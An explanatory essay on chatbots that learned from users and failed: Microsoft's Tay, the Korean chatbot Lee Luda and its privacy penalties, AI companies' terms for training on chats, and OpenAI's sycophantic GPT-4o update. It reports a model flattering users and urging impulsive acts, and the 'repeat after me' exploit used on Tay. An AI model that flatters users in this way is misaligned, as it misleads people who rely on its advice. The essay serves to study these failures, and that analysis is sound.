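Some systems that learned from users have failed publicly and caused trouble for their makers within a month of release, including Microsoft's Tay, the South Korean chatbot Lee Luda and an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o. Accounts by companies, reporters and regulators can show that such failures are possible and sometimes how they happened. They can't show how often they happen, because chatbots that learned from users without trouble and harms that went unnoticed don't get case reports. The accounts also rarely establish which of several causes was decisive, because companies rushing to fix a failure tend to reverse all their changes at once.

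### Tay

Microsoft launched Tay, a chatbot meant to entertain Americans aged 18 to 24, on Twitter in March 2016. It soon posted racist messages and denied the Holocaust. Microsoft suspended the account within 16 hours, after more than 96,000 tweets, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*.

International Business Times' *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour* reported that Tay's website had promised Tay would get smarter the more people chatted with it. Many people therefore assumed that Tay had learned to be abusive from users' abusive messages. BBC's *Tay* attributed the chatbot's views to "nurture, not nature".

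Peter Lee, Microsoft's head of research, wrote that a group of people had exploited a vulnerability in Tay in a coordinated attack. In his post, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, he said Microsoft had built in filters, run user studies and stress-tested Tay before the launch. He said the company had prepared for many kinds of abuse but overlooked this one.

He did not explain what the vulnerability was. PCWorld reported a common belief that the attackers typed "repeat after me" to make Tay repeat whatever they typed next and add it to its vocabulary.

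Tay learned from its attackers if it later used the phrases they had told it to repeat with people who hadn't asked for them, but not if it only repeated those phrases on command. To find out, someone would have to separate the tweets that followed a repeat command from the rest and look for phrases from the first group in the second. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison, so it is unknown how much of Tay's abusive output was repetition on command.

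Screenshots can't settle whether Tay learned from users, because anyone choosing a few tweets out of 96,000 could make almost any trend appear. That includes the trend described by one Twitter user, who wrote that Tay had gone from "humans are super cool" to "full nazi" in under 24 hours. Some tweets may not have come from learning at all. Tay gave several people nearly identical replies condemning Gamergate, an online harassment campaign, and observers suspected that Microsoft had written or edited them.

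The right fix depends on whether Tay learned the offensive phrases or only repeated them on command. Removing the command would stop a bot from repeating slurs on request, but filtering out trolls before training, as Ju and colleagues later did for BlenderBot 3, would not. If Tay did learn the phrases, its developers would also have had to find and delete them from what it had stored. Checking each message before it went out would have helped in both cases, but Tay was posting about 100 tweets a minute, far too many for the kind of human review that the Instagram agent's questions received.

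Microsoft apologised, took Tay offline and promised to bring it back only after fixing the vulnerability. The case is good evidence that an organised group can quickly make a public chatbot produce abuse, but much weaker evidence that ordinary conversation with hostile users would do the same.

### Lee Luda

Scatter Lab trained its chatbot Lee Luda on private messages from people who had never talked to it. The chatbot had the persona of a 20-year-old student and attracted more than 750,000 users on Facebook Messenger in less than a month. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *The First Case Where the Personal Information Protection Act was Applied*, about 600,000 people had submitted their messages from KakaoTalk, a popular messaging service, to two other Scatter Lab apps, Text At and Science of Love. The company trained Lee Luda on about 9.4 billion of these messages, more than 15,000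 per person, without removing names, phone numbers or addresses.

Scatter Lab also built a database of 100 million messages from women in their twenties. Lee Luda replied by selecting a message from it, so users read sentences that a real woman had written to somebody she knew.

In early January 2021, users complained that Lee Luda was making racist and homophobic remarks and insulting disabled people. It isn't clear how many of these remarks were abusive in the stored messages. Some probably were, but a harmless message can also become abusive in a new conversation. Someone may have written "I can't stand them" about mosquitoes, but it is hateful as an answer to a question about gay people. Removing every message that contained a slur would not prevent this.

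The complaints led to press reports, and on 12 January the Personal Information Protection Commission, South Korea's privacy regulator, opened an investigation. It found that Scatter Lab had also leaked personal details on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. From October 2019, the company had posted AI models there along with 1,431 KakaoTalk messages. These contained 22 first names and 34 locations, and revealed people's gender and whether they were friends or romantic partners.

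Accounts differ on whether the locations included districts and neighbourhoods. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that they did not, while Jo, in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'*, reports that they did. This matters because an acquaintance might recognise someone from a first name, a neighbourhood and a mention of their partner.

On 28 April 2021, the regulator fined Scatter Lab 103.3 million won (about $92,900) for eight violations of the privacy law. The terms of the two apps had mentioned "new service development", but the regulator ruled that this was not explicit consent, because people could not have guessed that it meant a chatbot trained on their private messages. According to Jo, Scatter Lab also violated the law by collecting data from children under 14 without their guardians' consent, handling information about people's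 sex lives without separate consent, and keeping the data of people who had closed their accounts.

The fine came to about 15 US cents for each of the 600,000 people. The ruling concerned only personal information, so it doesn't explain the abusive replies or penalise the company for them. Scatter Lab promised to carry out the corrective measures the regulator ordered.

On 12 June 2025, a Seoul court awarded some of the people affected much more, up to 400,000 won each, according to Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab*. Scatter Lab had argued that it had disguised people's identities well enough and that training the chatbot was scientific research, which doesn't require consent. The court rejected both arguments, and the company appealed.

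The Korea Times (2021) pointed out that Scatter Lab had no consent from the other people in the app users' conversations. Even valid consent from the users would not have covered them. They may have outnumbered the users, and many probably didn't know the apps existed.

### What users agree to now

Large AI companies now train on conversations people have with the companies' own chatbots, so asking for permission is easier than it was in Lee Luda's case. Most of these companies assume permission unless the user refuses.

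King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, examined 28 policies and help pages from six American developers: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They concluded that all six appeared to train on consumers' chats by default. The evidence on Amazon is weak. Its privacy policy doesn't mention AI training, so King and colleagues relied on a notice in its chatbot, and their own table lists Amazon's default as not specified.

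King and colleagues also found that paying businesses were usually excluded from training by default, while consumers had to look for an opt-out in a menu. Amazon, Meta and OpenAI kept some chats indefinitely. Only Microsoft described removing identifying details from users' chats before training on them, though OpenAI's current help page mentions steps to reduce personal information in its training data. Four of the six companies seemed to train on teenagers' chats, but for some of them the researchers inferred this from the lack of a stated exception.

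Policies are companies' own descriptions of what they do, and a developer may filter out more personal information than it mentions or apply its policy badly. King and colleagues also looked mainly at documents from May 2025, and several companies have changed their terms since. The table shows the terms as of autumn 2026, mostly from Engadget's *How to stop AI companies from training on your data*. The entry for GitHub's coding assistant comes from Windows Central's *Microsoft's GitHub is going to start using Copilot interactions to train AI* (2026).

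| Service (personal accounts) | Trains on chats by default | How to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes | Turn off "Improve the model for everyone", or use a Temporary Chat |
| Claude | Yes, since autumn 2025 | Turn off "Help improve our AI models", or use an incognito chat |
| Gemini | Yes | Turn off "Keep Activity", which also stops Google from saving chats to the user's history |
| Grok | Yes, and on public posts on X | Turn off data sharing in X's privacy settings |
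| Meta AI | Yes | No way in the United States; an objection form in the UK and EU |
| GitHub Copilot | Yes, since 24 April 2026 | Opt out |
| Microsoft Copilot | Not for foundation models since August 2026, according to Microsoft | Not needed for foundation models in the new app |

Accounts conflict on whether Microsoft trains models on Copilot chats. Engadget's guide from late September 2026 describes training as on by default, with a setting to turn it off. Microsoft states that it doesn't use chats in the version of the app released on 18 August to train foundation models. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' terms, found that Microsoft's September privacy statement no longer contained a sentence about training Copilot's models on conversations unless users opted out. Engadget may have described the older app. Microsoft's statement covers only foundation models, and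 the company still uses conversations to "improve Microsoft Copilot" in ways it doesn't specify.

Anthropic moved in the opposite direction when it announced new consumer terms on 28 August 2025. Until then, it had trained on consumers' chats only if they opted in. To keep using Claude, existing users now had to choose in a pop-up whether to allow training. The deadline was first 28 September, according to Engadget, but Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) now gives it as 8 October. If users allow training, Anthropic keeps their new and resumed chats for up to five years. If they refuse, the earlier 30-day retention period still applies.

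Anthropic presented this as giving users a choice. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, described it as a move from opt-in to opt-out. Both descriptions are fair. Anthropic asked every user directly instead of burying the setting in a menu, but someone who clicks through without reading has agreed to training on their data.

Opting out generally applies only to future training, and a company can't easily remove what a model has already learned. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, even after a user opts out, the company may use conversations flagged by its systems for safety review to train models that detect misuse. Google (2026) notes that its activity settings don't stop it from turning chats into anonymised data to improve its services.

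Rating a ChatGPT response can also undo a user's refusal to let their chats be used for training. Gemini has a similar exception for feedback, according to Business Today's *Can people at OpenAI, Google and Microsoft read your AI chats?*, and Anthropic may also train on rated conversations, after separating them from the user's ID. Consumentenbond's *Bescherm je privacy bij AI* (2026), a guide from the Dutch consumer association, therefore advises people not to use ChatGPT's thumbs buttons. If many people follow this advice, ratings will become even rarer and will underrepresent people who care about privacy.

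King and colleagues want the law to require developers to ask before training on anyone's chats, since most people never change a default. They also criticise OpenAI's phrase "Improve the model for everyone" for making people feel guilty about refusing. The main argument for the current default is that models learn more from a wide range of people. Microsoft made this argument when it still trained on Copilot chats, citing regional languages and local references. If developers had to ask first, they would probably get fewer conversations, and from less typical users, as happened with the public chat collections. But leaving an unread setting unchanged still isn't consent. Even the Instagram researchers, who didn't ask in advance, later sent each person a message explaining how to keep their answers out.

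None of these settings protects people mentioned in someone else's conversation. Suppose a man asks a chatbot how to support his sister after her HIV diagnosis, and mentions her job and the town where she lives. Only he can turn training off, and she may never find out he mentioned her. Even with her name removed, the other details could identify her. Language models sometimes reproduce parts of their training data, so training on this conversation carries a small risk of revealing her diagnosis to strangers. An agent that saved the diagnosis as a fact about the man's family would create a similar problem on a smaller scale.

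### The GPT-4o update

People who gave their messages to Text At didn't know they were training a chatbot. A GPT-4o update in April 2025 also went wrong, even though it used feedback from users who had pressed a button to rate the model's responses.

OpenAI trains the models in ChatGPT with several reward signals, such as whether a response is correct, helpful and safe. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update also included changes to the use of memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

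OpenAI hasn't published the weights it gave these signals, but a made-up example shows how changes that are harmless separately can cause trouble in combination. Suppose an honest response scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on thumbs ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If w is the weight on the ratings and 1 − w the weight on the primary signal, the rewards are

honest: 0.8 − 0.3w

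flattering: 0.6 + 0.3w

The honest response scores higher than the flattering one as long as w is below one third. A change that raised w from 0 to 0.2 would leave the honest response ahead, 0.74 to 0.66, and a test of that change would show no problem. A second change of the same size would raise w to 0.4, and the flattering response would then score higher, 0.72 to 0.68.

The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI acknowledged that this could be a safety problem, especially because so many people had started asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. OpenAI did not suggest that the model singled out vulnerable people the way the chatbots trained on simulated users did.

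OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem before release. The results of its automatic tests generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve a release measured sycophancy. In a small A/B test, users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style and did not identify sycophancy as the fault. OpenAI put the users' approval ahead of the testers' doubts and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

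The A/B test was poorly suited to finding this fault. It measured thumbs ratings, choices between responses, and how much people used the product. The update had been trained partly on thumbs ratings, so a model that had learned to win approval by flattery was likely to do well on the test too. Someone who likes a flattering answer and presses thumbs up is giving an honest rating, so neither asking for explicit ratings nor making sure they are sincere prevents sycophancy.

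The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, after watching early use and feedback, OpenAI had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night, to reduce the damage, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model reads before each conversation. On Monday 28 April it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Around 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, so a few days of bad advice could have reached many of them.

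In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It said it was revising its methods to weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily, and planned to let users choose among several default personalities. Long-term satisfaction should be a better guide when people come to regret following a chatbot's advice, as shoppers did in Liang and colleagues' experiment, but not when the chatbot has changed what they want. Offering a choice of personalities could make things worse for users who choose the most agreeable one.

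On 2 May, OpenAI announced changes to how it approves releases. It was adding tests for sycophancy and would treat problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a release, even if A/B results were good and the only evidence of a problem was testers' impressions. It also planned to let some users volunteer to try new versions early, and to announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

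The promise to act on testers' impressions addresses the mistake most directly, but it may be hard to keep. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, and testers could probably find something slightly off in most of them. Blocking a release every time would hold back many harmless updates, but overruling testers whenever users were pleased could repeat the April decision. OpenAI announced these measures within days of the rollback, so the announcements can't show how well the measures worked, only what the company intended.

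OpenAI's account makes it credible that thumbs ratings contributed to the sycophancy, but doesn't show that they were decisive. The company called its explanation an early assessment. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. The rollback removed all the changes at once, so it couldn't show which was responsible. To separate the effects of the new reward, the memory changes and the newer data, OpenAI would have to compare eight versions of the model, one for each combination, and it hasn't published such a comparison.
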